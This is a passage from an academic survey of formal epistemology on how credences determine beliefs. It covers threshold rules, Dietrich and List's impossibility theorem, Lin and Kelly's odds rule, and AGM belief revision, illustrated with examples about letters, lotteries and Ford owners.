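Under the threshold rule, whether the recipient believes "not Dan" depends only on her credence in "not Dan". Dietrich and List call this propositionwise independence. It allows different thresholds for different propositions, but belief in one proposition can't depend on credences in others. The exceptions proposed by Pollock, Ryan and Douven all violate it.

Dietrich and List approach the problem through the theory of voting. If ten of twenty voters accuse Ann, six Ben, three Cara and one Dan, the share who accept "not Dan" is 0.95. In general, such shares obey the laws of probability, just as credences do, so a rule that turns credences into beliefs also turns shares of votes into a group verdict. A threshold for belief becomes a supermajority requirement, which causes the same trouble. If three experts each reject a different one of three claims, the group accepts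 all three by two-thirds majorities, though every expert denies that all three are true.

Their main theorem concerns four conditions on a rule for turning credences into beliefs:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every probabilistically coherent assignment of credences.
- Belief consistency and completeness: the resulting beliefs are consistent and include, for every proposition, either that proposition or its negation.
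- Propositionwise independence: if two assignments give a proposition the same credence, the rule returns belief in it for both or for neither.
- Certainty preservation: if all of a person's credences are 0 or 1, she believes exactly the propositions with credence 1.

No rule satisfies all four if the propositions are closed under negation and conjunction and include more than one pair of a contingent proposition and its negation. (A contingent proposition is neither a tautology nor a contradiction.) A question with three possible answers is enough to produce such a set of propositions.

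To prove this, Dietrich and List turn the supposed rule into a voting method by applying it to vote shares instead of degrees of belief. The method would satisfy the corresponding conditions on voting. But by a known theorem, closely related to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 result about combining preferences, only a dictatorship, where one voter's opinions always become the group's, satisfies those conditions. A method that uses only vote shares can't single out one voter, so the supposed rule can't exist.

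Completeness is an unreasonable demand because it forbids suspending judgement on anything. Dietrich and List start with it and then replace it with closure. The certainty rule is then the only rule that satisfies the conditions.

In the letter example, if a rule lets someone believe "not Dan" at a credence of 0.95, then by independence it does so whatever her other credences are.

1. Give Ann 0.95 and Dan 0.05. The person believes "not Dan". She also believes "Ann or Dan", which has credence 1. By closure she believes "Ann", so 0.95 is always enough for "Ann".
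2. Now give Ann 0.95 and Ben 0.05. She believes "Ann", so by closure she believes "not Ben", and 0.95 is always enough for that too. Similar steps reach every contingent proposition about the letter.
3. Give Ann 0.90, Ben 0.05 and Cara 0.05. She believes "not Ben" and "not Cara" at 0.95 and "not Dan" at 1. By closure she believes "Ann", now at only 0.90. So 0.90 is also enough for every contingent proposition.
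4. Each repetition doubles the permitted doubt, which takes the sufficient credence to 0.80, then 0.60, then 0.20. Someone who gives Ann and Ben 0.20 each would then believe that Ann wrote the letter and that Ben did.

Any starting credence below 1 leads to a similar contradiction, because the doubt keeps doubling. The proof doesn't assume that the possibilities are equally probable, so the objection to Douven and Williamson's theorem doesn't apply to it. But the proof doesn't cover rules that depend on more than the credence in the proposition itself.

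Credences could therefore still determine beliefs, but if closure holds and people believe anything uncertain, whether someone believes a proposition can't depend only on their credence in it. The simple rule with its cutoff at 0.75 shows how belief can depend on the whole distribution. It returns "Ann or Ben" for the recipient's actual credences. If they were 0.65 for Ann, 0.15 for Ben and 0.20 for Cara, "Ann or Ben" would still have a credence of 0.80, but the rule would return "Ann or Cara". The beliefs differ only because the credences in other propositions differ, so belief still supervenes on credence.

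This weakens Foley's comparison between "believes" and "tall". "Tallest in the room" would be a better comparison. People's heights determine who is tallest, but we can't tell whether Ann is by measuring only her.

### What a defender can give up

Someone who finds the certainty rule too strict has to drop one of the assumptions behind these results.

| Assumption dropped | What becomes possible | Price |
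|---|---|---|
| Completeness, keeping closure | Only the certainty rule | People have very few beliefs |
| Universal domain | Threshold rules for people whose credences cause no conflict | No answer for people with lottery-like credences |
| Closure | Consistent beliefs with a high enough threshold | People can't freely combine their beliefs |
| Consistency | Lower thresholds, with contradictions only in larger groups of beliefs | People knowingly hold beliefs that can't all be true |
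| Certainty preservation, keeping completeness | Only rules that always return the same beliefs | Credences make no difference |
| Propositionwise independence | Rules that use the whole distribution | The credence in X no longer settles whether to believe X |

One can also escape Douven and Williamson's theorem by dropping the requirement that the condition for belief be structural. They suggest that the condition might mention something like knowledge, though they doubt that this would produce a plausible rule. On Williamson's view, what a person knows has probability 1 on her evidence, so a condition requiring knowledge would exclude any proposition with a lower probability.

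Dietrich and List would prefer to give up propositionwise independence or weaken closure. They point out that independence is justified in voting because it prevents members of a group from getting the verdict they want on one claim by misreporting their views on others. A person forming her own beliefs presumably has no such problem. And since propositions bear on one another, it seems natural that belief in one should depend on credences in several.

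Leitgeb's rule and Lin and Kelly's both give up independence, but so do some much less attractive rules. Under one of Dietrich and List's example rules, a person applies a threshold to a few chosen premises and then believes whatever follows from the ones she accepts. Suppose there are three equally probable possibilities, and each of three premises is false in just one of them, a different one for each premise. Her credence in each premise is 2/3, so if the threshold is low enough, she believes all three. She then also believes their conjunction, in which her credence is 0.

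Another rule chooses the consistent and closed set of beliefs closest to the person's credences. It counts a belief as 1 and the lack of one as 0, and adds up the differences from the credences over all propositions. In the letter example, believing "Ann" and everything that follows from it gives a total distance of 4.0, compared with 4.8 for "Ann or Ben", so the recipient would believe that Ann wrote the letter even though her credence in this is only 0.50. When the rule counts every proposition about a question, it always favours the single most probable answer, unless there is a tie. If one ticket in a million-ticket lottery had a slightly better chance than the rest, a person following the rule would have to believe that it will win.

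## What happens to beliefs when new evidence arrives

A rule can return consistent, logically closed beliefs at every moment and still handle new evidence badly. Lin and Kelly show this with an unfair lottery in which ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 each have a 1/4 chance. Suppose someone's credences match these chances, and she believes every proposition in which her credence is at least 3/4, along with everything that follows from those beliefs. Her credence that ticket 2 will lose is 3/4, as is her credence that ticket 3 will lose, so she believes both and concludes that ticket 1 will win. Her beliefs are consistent, as they always are with three tickets and a threshold above 2/3.

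The organisers then withdraw ticket 3. When she conditions on this, her credences become 2/3 for ticket 1 and 1/3 for ticket 2. Her credence that ticket 2 will lose has dropped from 3/4 to 2/3, so she stops believing it, and nothing else she believes implies that ticket 1 will win. She therefore gives up her belief that ticket 1 will win, even though her credence in it has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

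This is very odd, because "ticket 3 will lose" follows from "ticket 1 will win", so she has dropped a belief on learning that one of its consequences is true. She violates the principle that nobody should give up a belief on learning something it entails. Lin and Kelly call this principle Hypothetico-deductive Monotonicity, after the view in philosophy of science that a theory gains support when its consequences turn out to be true.

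Giving up closure would not fully solve the problem for the threshold view. Without closure, she would not believe that ticket 1 will win, since her credence in that is only 1/2. But she would still lose her belief that ticket 2 will lose on learning something else that she already believed. Shear and Fitelson (2018) prove in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* that this never happens to someone whose threshold beliefs are already closed. Suppose she believes both X and E, learns E, and stops believing X. Then her credence in X given E is below t, so her credence in "X and E" was also below t. She therefore didn't believe "X and E", which means her beliefs were not closed.

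Raising the threshold makes the problem rarer and milder, but only a threshold of 1 removes it. For any threshold t above 2/3 and below 1, suppose her credence is 1 − t in each of tickets 2 and 3, which leaves 2t − 1 for ticket 1. She believes that ticket 1 will win. After the organisers withdraw ticket 3, her credence in ticket 1 is (2t − 1)/t, which is always less than t, so she stops believing it. Her credence falls short of the threshold by (1 − t)²/t, which is about 0.083 at a threshold of 0.75, 0.011 at 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. The lottery paradox, by contrast, disappears for any given number of tickets once the threshold is high enough.

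### Believing something whichever way a matter turns out

Perhaps the trouble comes from using the same threshold for every proposition. Suppose she requires a credence of 0.8 to believe that a ticket will lose, but only 2/3 to believe that one will win. If she believes that tickets 2 and 3 will each lose, her credence that ticket 1 will win is at least 0.6. After the organisers withdraw ticket 3, that credence rises to at least 0.75, which is enough for her to go on believing that ticket 1 will win.

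But now suppose the chances are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. She believes that ticket 3 will lose, because her credence in that is 0.85. She has no opinion about whether ticket 2 will lose or whether ticket 1 will win, because her credences in those are only 0.75 and 0.60.

- If she learns that ticket 3 has lost, her credence in ticket 1 rises to about 0.71. She believes that it will win, and hence that ticket 2 will lose.
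- If she learns that ticket 3 has won, she is certain that ticket 2 has lost.

So whatever she learned about ticket 3, she would believe that ticket 2 will lose, but she doesn't believe it now. This violates a principle Lin and Kelly call Case Reasoning, which people rely on whenever they argue that a plan will succeed however some open matter turns out. Lin and Kelly compare it to van Fraassen's reflection principle, which here would mean that someone who knows she will come to accept a proposition whatever she learns should accept it already.

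If a person believes whatever reaches a single credence threshold, she cannot lack a belief now that she would hold whether she learned that ticket 3 won or that it lost. Her present credence in a proposition is a weighted average of the credences she would have in those two cases, so if both reach the threshold, the average does too.

Could some other pair of thresholds avoid both problems? Let w be the threshold for believing that a ticket will win and l the threshold for believing that it will lose, both below 1.

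1. To keep her belief in ticket 1 when the organisers withdraw ticket 3, she needs w to be lower than l. If tickets 2 and 3 each have a credence of 1 − l, then her credence in ticket 1 after the withdrawal is (2l − 1)/l, which is less than l, so only a lower threshold for winning can save the belief.
2. But if w is lower than l, Case Reasoning fails for some credences. Give ticket 3 a tiny credence and divide the rest between tickets 1 and 2 in the ratio w to 1 − w. If ticket 3 loses, her credence in ticket 1 is exactly w, so she believes that ticket 1 will win and ticket 2 will lose. If ticket 3 wins, ticket 2 loses anyway. At present, though, her credence in ticket 1 is just below w, and her credence that ticket 2 will lose is just above w and so below l. She believes neither.

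Lin and Kelly state the general result, which allows each proposition its own threshold. If there are at least three tickets and every threshold is below 1, at least one of the two problems arises.

In the triangle of credences, the border of a threshold zone runs parallel to one of the sides. Conditioning moves a person's point along a line through a corner, so it can move her out of a zone she ought to stay in. Lin and Kelly prove that if a consistent rule satisfies the usual logic of conditional belief and the requirement about moving towards a corner, the borders of each answer's zone must follow lines through the corners. The odds are constant along these lines, so they propose a rule based on odds.

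### Tracking

The harmony that Lin and Kelly want between beliefs and credences can be written as an equation. Let μ be a person's credences, μ|E her credences after conditioning on E, and α(μ) the strongest proposition that her acceptance rule returns. Let ∗ be her method for revising beliefs, so that α(μ) ∗ E is her strongest belief after she revises directly on E. The method tracks conditioning if

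α(μ) ∗ E = α(μ|E)

for all credences μ and all evidence E with a credence above zero.

Stated this way, the demand is trivial. Whatever the rule, she can define α(μ) ∗ E as the right-hand side, and the equation holds automatically. The threshold rule with its cutoff at 3/4 tracks conditioning in this sense, although it makes her drop her belief in ticket 1. So does a rule on which the letter's recipient believes that Dan wrote it whatever her credences are. But under this definition, her old beliefs play no part in reaching the new ones.

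Tracking becomes a serious demand when the method can't use the credences. Mierzewski calls the search for a well-behaved rule and a method that meet this demand "the tracking problem". The line between using credences and not using them is not perfectly sharp. He shows that one can describe the revisions that go with Leitgeb's stability rule without mentioning numbers, but he grants that the description is intricate enough to encode some probabilistic constraints implicitly.

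### Inclusion and Preservation

The simplest method that ignores credences is to add the evidence to one's beliefs and draw the consequences, provided no contradiction results. In terms of a person's strongest belief B, this combines two requirements from the AGM theory:

- Inclusion: "B and E" entails B ∗ E. She gains no beliefs except those that follow from her old beliefs and the evidence.
- Preservation, which forbids her to drop beliefs when the evidence is compatible with all of them: if B is compatible with E, then B ∗ E entails "B and E".

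If a method satisfies both, her new strongest belief after compatible evidence is simply "B and E".

The threshold rule always satisfies Inclusion. A person's credence in X given E is never higher than her credence in "if E then X", read as "not E, or X". So if her credence in X reaches the threshold after she learns E, her credence in the conditional had already reached it, and she could have deduced X from the conditional and E. This makes learning from experience look like mere deduction, which seems wrong. Shear and Fitelson reply that evidence can also undermine the old beliefs she would need for the deduction.

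The threshold rule violates Preservation. In Genin's example about who in an office owns a Ford, someone has a credence of 0.6 that Alice does, 0.3 that Bob does and 0.1 that nobody does. With a threshold of 0.8, the only uncertain proposition she believes is "Alice or Bob", at 0.9. She then learns that Alice doesn't own it. This is compatible with her belief, so according to Preservation she should still believe "Alice or Bob" and conclude that Bob owns the Ford. But her credence that Bob owns it is now 0.75 and her credence that nobody does is 0.25, so under the threshold rule she stops believing "Alice or Bob". The same happens with any threshold above 0.75 and up to 0.9.

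In Lin and Kelly's version, one colleague has shown everybody car keys and a driving licence, and the other has done nothing. Almost all the evidence that somebody owns a Ford is evidence that the first colleague does. If that colleague turns out to have been pretending, it seems sensible to stop believing that anybody owns one. Lin and Kelly conclude that a theory of rational belief that fits such cases has to violate Preservation. Keith Lehrer used a similar case in the 1960s to argue that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. If the second colleague does own a Ford, the belief that somebody does is true and well supported, but the support comes from the falsehood that the first colleague owns one.

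In an example from Shear and Fitelson, someone draws an object at random from an urn containing four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. A person who knows what is in the urn has a credence of 0.9 that if the object is red, it is a circle, since only the red square would make this false. Her credence is this high mainly because the object is probably black. With a threshold of 0.85, she believes the conditional. When she learns that the object is red, her credence in it drops to 2/3. Under Preservation, she would keep the belief and conclude that the object is a circle, although one of the three red objects is a square.

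Her threshold gives one way to measure how bad it is to keep believing that the object is a circle. On the accuracy scoring that Dorst uses, a threshold of 0.85 means that a false belief is about 5.7 times as bad as a true one is good. Keeping the belief then has an expected value of about −1.2, compared with 0 for having no opinion. Shear and Fitelson show that, if a person's threshold beliefs are closed and consistent, AGM takes on extra risk whenever it disagrees with the threshold rule about how she should respond to compatible evidence. In those cases, AGM leaves her with all the beliefs the threshold rule allows plus some more.

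As with the review paradox, a defender of Preservation can reply that believing something means taking it for granted, so a person who hesitates about Bob never believed "Alice or Bob". But the defender then has to explain how a person with a credence of 0.9 comes to take "Alice or Bob" for granted, and the threshold rule doesn't explain this.

Suppose a colleague in the Ford example has credences of 0.5 for Alice, 0.4 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody, and also uses a threshold of 0.8. He has the same beliefs. When he learns that Alice doesn't own the Ford, his credence in Bob rises to 0.8, so he believes that Bob does. Two people with the same beliefs and threshold respond differently to the same evidence, so no method that starts from their beliefs alone could track conditioning for both. A method that did would need further information, such as a ranking of the answers by plausibility.

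### Why no sensible rule keeps both

Lin and Kelly prove that the failure extends beyond threshold rules. If a question has at least three answers, no sensible acceptance rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation. A sensible rule never returns a contradiction. It is not too cautious, since each answer has a region with some area, and not too opinionated, since some disjunction also has such a region. It is also monotone, meaning that moving straight towards an answer's corner never removes belief in that answer.

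The proof shows that a rule must be too opinionated if it tracks conditioning, satisfies Inclusion and Preservation, and has all the other properties. The steps below use a triangle with Alice, Bob and nobody at its corners.

1. Start from a point inside the region where the rule returns "Alice". Learning "Alice or Bob" moves the point onto the side between those two corners. By Preservation and tracking, the rule still returns "Alice" there, and by monotonicity it does so all the way to Alice's corner. The same reasoning applies at both ends of every side, so each side has a stretch at each end where the rule returns the answer at that corner.
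2. On the side between Alice and nobody, let *a* be the point where Alice's stretch ends. On the side between Bob and nobody, let *b* be the point where Bob's stretch ends. Draw a line from *a* to Bob's corner and another from *b* to Alice's corner, and call the point where they cross *d*.
3. Take any point inside the small triangle formed by Alice's corner, *a* and *d*. Learning "not Bob" moves it into Alice's stretch, where the rule returns "Alice". By Inclusion, the original belief together with "not Bob" must entail "Alice", so the original belief was "Alice", "Bob" or "Alice or Bob". Learning "not Alice" moves the point onto the side between Bob and nobody, but outside Bob's stretch. If the original belief had been "Bob" or "Alice or Bob", Preservation would require the rule to return "Bob" there, and it doesn't. The original belief was therefore "Alice".
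4. Now let someone at a point inside that small triangle learn that the owner is Alice or Bob. Her point moves away from nobody's corner onto the side between Alice and Bob. By Preservation, the rule returns "Alice" wherever it lands. These landing points fill the side from Alice's corner to a point *c*, which is where *d* itself would land. By the same argument, the rule returns "Bob" from Bob's corner to *c*. The only place on this side where it could return "Alice or Bob" is *c* itself.
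5. Suppose the rule returned "Alice or Bob", or no opinion at all, throughout some region with area. That region would contain two points with different odds between Alice and Bob. On learning that the owner is Alice or Bob, people at those points would move to different places on the side between the two corners. By Inclusion and Preservation, the rule would return "Alice or Bob" at both places, but step 4 leaves room for only one.

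The same argument works for the other pairs of answers, so the rule gives a full answer to the question almost everywhere. Even someone who thought Alice, Bob and nobody almost equally likely would nearly always have to believe one of the three.

The theorem does not apply to the certainty rule because that rule is too cautious, accepting "Alice" only when its probability is 1. The theorem does apply to the simple rule that adds up the most probable answers until their total probability reaches 0.75, because that rule is sensible, so it must fail in some case. It violates Preservation when the letter's recipient learns that Ann is innocent and the rule makes Cara a suspect again.

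One response is to give up part of tracking. Lin and Kelly report Leitgeb's result that a sensible rule can satisfy the AGM axioms and half of the equation. Any belief a person reaches by revising her beliefs directly is then one she would also reach by updating her credences and reapplying the rule, but the second method may yield further beliefs. Leitgeb achieves this by applying an AGM method to the beliefs themselves, without conditioning. Lin and Kelly object that this imposes Preservation on beliefs without explaining why a Bayesian should accept it. They keep the whole equation and give up Preservation. This seems the more natural choice after the Ford example, at least for anyone who wants to allow belief at a credence of 0.9. Someone who thinks belief involves taking things for granted is more likely to side with Leitgeb.

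### The golden ratio

The threshold rule can satisfy Preservation if the threshold is low enough and the beliefs happen to be closed. Shear and Fitelson consider a person who applies a threshold without adding whatever follows from the resulting beliefs. They show that if her threshold is at most about 0.618, and her beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after she learns something, she satisfies all six basic AGM postulates. These are Inclusion, Preservation, and the requirements that she believe what she learns, treat logically equivalent evidence alike, and have new beliefs that are closed and consistent. Shear and Fitelson largely credit the discovery to Jonathan Weisberg.

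To derive the number, suppose that her beliefs are closed and consistent, and that she believes X but stops believing it when she learns E, which was compatible with everything she believed.

1. She didn't already believe E, because learning something she believed would not have cost her any beliefs. Her credence in E was therefore below t.
2. Her credence in X given E is also below t, since she has stopped believing X. Multiplying the two, her credence in "E and X" was below t².
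3. She didn't believe "E and X are not both true", because together with X this would have ruled out E. Her credence in it was therefore below t, and so her credence in "E and X" was above 1 − t.

So 1 − t is less than t², which is true only if t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618). With a lower threshold, she can't lose a belief in this way. In the Ford example, someone with a threshold of 0.6 already believes that Alice owns the Ford. Learning that Alice doesn't own it would contradict her beliefs, so Preservation doesn't apply.

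This doesn't conflict with Lin and Kelly's theorem, which applies only to beliefs that are closed and consistent. The beliefs of a person with a low threshold often aren't. Suppose someone has a threshold of 0.6 and gives a credence of 1/3 to each of the three possible answers: Alice, Bob and nobody. She believes that each answer is false, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

It covers very few states of belief. Closed threshold beliefs leave open only answers with a credence above 1 − t. At a threshold of 0.618 or less, that means a credence above 0.38, so at most two answers can be open. The person either believes a full answer or leaves two open, as with credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The letter's recipient is in neither position, because with any threshold above 1/2 and up to 0.618, she believes "not Ben", "not Cara" and "not Dan" but doesn't believe "Ann", which has a credence of 0.50.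 *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) characterises the probability distributions for which some threshold gives closed beliefs, and the conditions under which beliefs that aren't closed become closed after revision.

Shear and Fitelson suggest that the result gives defenders of the threshold rule a value that isn't arbitrary. But another of their results favours thresholds above that same value, 0.618. Suppose three tickets have chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 of winning, and someone with a threshold of 0.6 believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose. If she learns that ticket 3 has lost, as she believed, her credence that ticket 2 will win rises to 2/3, so she reverses her other belief and now believes that ticket 2 will win. Shear and Fitelson prove that this can't happen if the threshold is above 0.618, whether or not her beliefs are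 closed. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) considers five principles about how people should respond to compatible evidence, and finds that threshold theories satisfy only the ban on reversing beliefs, and only above this value. Someone who wants to avoid reversals therefore has a reason to set the threshold above 0.618, even though Preservation gives a reason to set it at or below that value.

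## Rejecting answers by their odds

Lin and Kelly give up Preservation because they have a rule that tracks conditioning without it. Under the odds rule, a person compares her credence in each answer with her credence in the most probable one. She rejects an answer H if

p(H) / max p < 1/t

where max p is her highest credence in any answer and t is a fixed number greater than 1. Her strongest accepted proposition is the disjunction of the remaining answers. With t at 3, for example, she rejects an answer when the front-runner is more than three times as probable.

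| Suspect | Credence | Credence divided by Ann's | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 1.00 | open | open |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.60 | open | open |
| Cara | 0.15 | 0.30 | rejected | open |
| Dan | 0.05 | 0.10 | rejected | rejected |

So the letter's recipient believes that Ann or Ben wrote it if t is 3, and that Ann, Ben or Cara wrote it if t is 4. If t is below 5/3, she believes that Ann wrote it, and if t is 10 or more, she has no opinion.

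The most probable answer always survives, because its ratio to itself is 1 and 1/t is less than 1. Her beliefs are therefore always consistent. In a fair lottery every ticket has a ratio of 1, so she rejects none of them, however many there are. Even if one of a million tickets has twice the chance of any other, she still has no opinion about which will win when t is 3.

The rule also works with infinitely many answers. Genin describes a doctor whose credence that her patient will survive exactly n months is 1/2ⁿ. With t at 1,023, she rejects every answer of eleven months or more and believes that the patient will survive at most ten months. Her credence in that is about 0.999.

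Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, measure how often the rule lets people believe something that isn't certain. They replace t with a threshold θ between 0.5 and 1, where t = θ/(1 − θ), so that the odds rule and the threshold rule agree when a question has only two answers. If all distributions over three answers are equally likely, the odds rule with θ at 0.9 (t = 9) produces at least one uncertain belief for 39% of them, compared with 51% for the threshold rule. With four answers, the shares are 54% and 78%. These figures are only a rough guide to real people, whose credences depend on evidence rather than random draws.

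### Lines of constant odds

In the triangle for Ann, Ben and Cara, the points where Ann is three times as probable as Cara form a straight line from Ben's corner to the opposite side. The odds rule's borders all follow lines like this. When the recipient learns that Ben is innocent, her point also moves along a line through Ben's corner. Two different lines through that corner meet only there, so her point can't cross the border between rejecting Cara and leaving Cara open.

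This solves both of Lin and Kelly's problems for thresholds. In the lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a person with t at 1.5 believes that ticket 1 will win. She still believes it after the organisers withdraw ticket 3, because the odds between tickets 1 and 2 are still 2 to 1. In the lottery with chances of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a person with t at 2 already believes that ticket 2 will lose, without needing news about ticket 3.

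The rule also satisfies Leitgeb's requirement that learning what one already believes should leave one's beliefs unchanged. Such evidence never excludes the most probable answer, so the ratio of each remaining answer's probability to that answer's probability stays the same.

### Revising beliefs with a plausibility order

To revise her beliefs without going back to her credences, the recipient needs to remember something about how the suspects compare. Lin and Kelly count one answer as more plausible than another when it is more than t times as probable. If t is 3, Ann is more plausible than Cara and Dan, and Ben is more plausible than Dan. No other pair is ordered, since Ben is only twice as probable as Cara, and Cara is exactly three times as probable as Dan. The recipient rules out every suspect who is less plausible than another and accepts the disjunction of the rest, which is again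 "Ann or Ben".

When she learns something, she crosses off the suspects it excludes, keeps the rest of the order unchanged, and again accepts the suspects with nobody above them. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed this method of revision in 1987, without explaining plausibility in terms of probability. If she learns that Ann is innocent, the only comparison left is that Ben is more plausible than Dan, so she believes "Ben or Cara". Conditioning gives the same result, because her new credences are 0.60 for Ben, 0.30 for Cara and 0.10 for Dan, and the odds rule rejects only Dan. Under the simple rule, she lost her lunchtime belief about Ben overnight, but under the odds rule she suspects both Ben and Cara from lunchtime on.

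The two routes always agree because conditioning multiplies the credence in each surviving answer by the same number. The odds between those answers therefore stay the same, and so does their order.

The order holds much less information than the credences. Three answers have only nineteen possible orders:

- one in which no answer is more plausible than another
- six in which one answer is more plausible than one other, and the third is unordered
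- three in which one answer is more plausible than both others
- three in which two answers are each more plausible than the third
- six that rank all three

With four answers, a single threshold allows 183 orders. Lin and Kelly argue that someone who revises in this way is not secretly consulting her probabilities, because identifying her exact credences would take infinitely precise information.

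But the order contains more information than her beliefs, as the example of the Ford shows. When t is 3, someone with credences of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody believes "Alice or Bob", and so does a colleague with credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For the first person, only Alice is more plausible than "nobody", since the odds of Bob over "nobody" are exactly 3 to 1 and don't exceed t. For the colleague, both Alice and Bob are more plausible than "nobody". If they learn that Alice doesn't own a Ford, the first person believes "Bob or nobody" and the colleague believes that Bob does. The colleague's beliefs obey Preservation here because each answer she had left open was more than three times as probable as the one she had rejected.

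This seems the right way to treat the two cases. It also means that people can set their credences aside only if they remember both what they believe and which answers are much more probable than which others.

### Why plausibility orders lead to odds

Suppose an acceptance rule uses a plausibility order, as above, for each set of credences. Lin and Kelly prove that the rule tracks conditioning and is monotone towards the corners if and only if it orders each pair of answers by comparing their odds with a fixed threshold for that pair.

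The main idea of the proof is fairly simple:

1. Take any two answers, say Ann and Cara, and suppose the recipient learns that one of them wrote the letter. Her new credences depend only on the old odds between the two.
2. Because the rule tracks conditioning, the order between Ann and Cara is the same before and after she learns this. So it depends only on their odds.
3. If Ann is more plausible than Cara at some odds, the rule returns "Ann" once only those two are left. By monotonicity, it also returns "Ann" at any odds more favourable to her. There must therefore be a threshold above which Ann is more plausible.

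Conversely, an odds-based rule tracks conditioning because conditioning preserves odds. It is monotone because moving straight towards Ann's corner raises her odds against everyone else and does not change the odds among the others.

The theorem allows a separate threshold for each ordered pair of answers, so Leitgeb's complaint about 56 thresholds for eight answers applies here. But the thresholds can't all be chosen independently. If the threshold is 3 for both Ann against Ben and Ben against Cara, then whenever both odds are above 3 to 1, Ann is more plausible than Ben and Ben is more plausible than Cara, so Ann must be more plausible than Cara. The threshold for Ann against Cara can therefore be at most 9.

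The best way to resist the theorem is to question its assumption that belief is based on an order of the answers. The threshold rule doesn't use such an order, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### A threshold and a weight for each answer

Lin and Kelly also describe an intermediate rule, more general than the single threshold but less general than the full version, that gives each answer its own threshold. Suppose Dan has sent threatening letters before, and the recipient wants odds of more than 20 to 1 before she rules him out, but only 3 to 1 for the others. Then she believes "Ann, Ben or Dan". She rules out Cara but not Dan, although her credence is 0.85 that Cara is innocent and 0.95 that Dan is.

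Another version multiplies each credence by a weight between 0 and 1 before comparing them. Lin and Kelly take from Levi the idea that weights could reflect how informative an answer is. Quantum mechanics, for instance, is far more informative than the catch-all answer "anything else". Suppose a physicist gives a theory a credence of 0.30 and "anything else" 0.70, and sets t at 2.

| Weight of "anything else" | Weighted credences (theory, anything else) | Result |
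|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.70 | believes "anything else" |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.35 | no opinion |
| 0.2 | 0.30, 0.14 | believes the theory |

Fixed weights don't interfere with tracking, since conditioning also preserves the weighted odds. But with them, the physicist can end up believing a theory that she thinks is more likely false than true, even when there is only one alternative. A defender of weights therefore has to explain why informativeness should have so much influence, and how to measure it.

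Kelly and Lin modify the rule again in a later chapter, *Beliefs, Probabilities, and Their Coherent Correspondence* (2021). They ask which ways of matching beliefs with credences stay coherent as evidence comes in, and propose a family of ways that do. Genin reports that their modified rule makes the threshold depend on content and may allow some beliefs about who will win a lottery. In a fair lottery, it could do this only by treating some tickets differently from others, because a rule that treats them all alike must reject all of them or none.

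### Believing what is probably false

The odds rule can produce improbable beliefs even without weights. Suppose there are twenty-four answers, one with a credence of 0.31 and the others with 0.03 each, and t is 10. The ratio of each other answer's credence to the highest is about 0.097, which is below 1/10, so the person rejects all twenty-three and believes the remaining answer, even though she thinks it is 69% likely to be false. With a thousand answers, she could believe one with a credence of only 0.01.

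The trouble is that her credence in her strongest belief can be low when there are many answers. Each rejected answer has less than 1/t of the front-runner's credence, so with n answers, her credence in her strongest belief is always above t/(t + n − 1). This lower bound is 0.5 for the four suspects with t = 3, and about 0.30 for twenty-four answers with t = 10.

Someone who finds the belief absurd needs a way to avoid the following argument for it. If she learned that the truth was either the front-runner or one particular rival, her credence in the front-runner would rise to about 0.91, and it seems reasonable to believe it then. The same is true for every other rival. Logicians who study conditional belief usually accept a principle called Or, of which Case Reasoning is an instance. According to Or, if she would believe X on learning E and would also believe X on learning F, then she would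 believe X on learning "E or F". Applying Or repeatedly until it covers all the rivals leads to believing the front-runner now, at a credence of 0.31.

So the objector must either deny that 0.91 is enough for belief or reject Or. A defender of the threshold rule will readily reject Or, since each comparison with a rival leaves a small doubt and Or does not account for how these doubts add up. The preface paradox has the same structure, with the claims in the book in place of the rivals.

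The odds rule has some support in ordinary speech. In Dorst's lottery, where Steve has 480 tickets and nobody else has more than one, the rule gives the natural answer, "Steve", for any t below 480. But this result suits only the weak notion of belief, and a proposition with credence 0.31 is a poor premise for most reasoning.

One could also add a separate requirement of high probability. In *Belief and probability*, Arló-Costa and Pedersen (2012) discuss a version of the odds rule that they call the ratio rule, and acknowledge that what it accepts need not be probable. They suggest that philosophers who think belief requires high probability could use the rule only where its results are highly probable as well. The account in *Belief Revision from Probability* requires beliefs to be sufficiently probable as well as sensitive to the relative probabilities of the answers. Any such combination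 gives up part of the odds rule's appeal. If it allows belief at probability 0.91 when two answers are left but forbids it at 0.31 when all twenty-four are left, it violates Or.

### Levi's complaint

Levi stated the odds rule in 1996 but rejected it because, according to Lin and Kelly, it lacked a decision-theoretic justification. He thought of accepting an answer as a choice that a person should be able to defend by what she expects to gain from it. Believing the front-runner at 0.31 is hard to defend in this way. On the accuracy scoring Dorst uses, with a false belief twice as bad as a true one is good, believing it has an expected value of −1.07, while suspending judgement has a value of 0.

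Lin and Kelly defend the rule differently, arguing that it preserves logical structure. In their paper on the lottery paradox, they represent the propositions about three suspects as corners of a cube. Each suspect's coordinate is 1 if the proposition leaves that suspect open and 0 if it rules the suspect out, so "Ann or Ben" is (1, 1, 0). The other points stand for something like graded propositions, which leave a suspect open to some degree.

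They then connect the cube with the triangle of credences by straight lines from the corner (0, 0, 0). The line through "Ann or Ben" meets the triangle at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the credences that the principle of indifference recommends to someone who knows only that it was one of those two. Credences of 0.526 for Ann, 0.316 for Ben and 0.158 for Cara correspond to the point (1, 0.6, 0.3) on the surface of the cube. These coordinates are the ratios that the odds rule uses.

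One point of the cube entails another if none of its coordinates is higher. If one set of credences entails another, a rule that respects this structure should return a belief for the first that entails the belief it returns for the second. The odds rule passes this test, because an answer that falls below 1/t at the weaker point also falls below it at the stronger one. The simple rule fails. With a cutoff of 0.75, it returns "Ann or Ben" for credences of about 0.417, 0.375 and 0.208, which correspond to (1, 0.9, 0.5). If Ben's coordinate alone drops to 0.4, the credences become about 0.526, 0.211 and 0.263, and the rule returns "Ann or Cara". It no longer rejects Cara, although her odds against Ann are unchanged.

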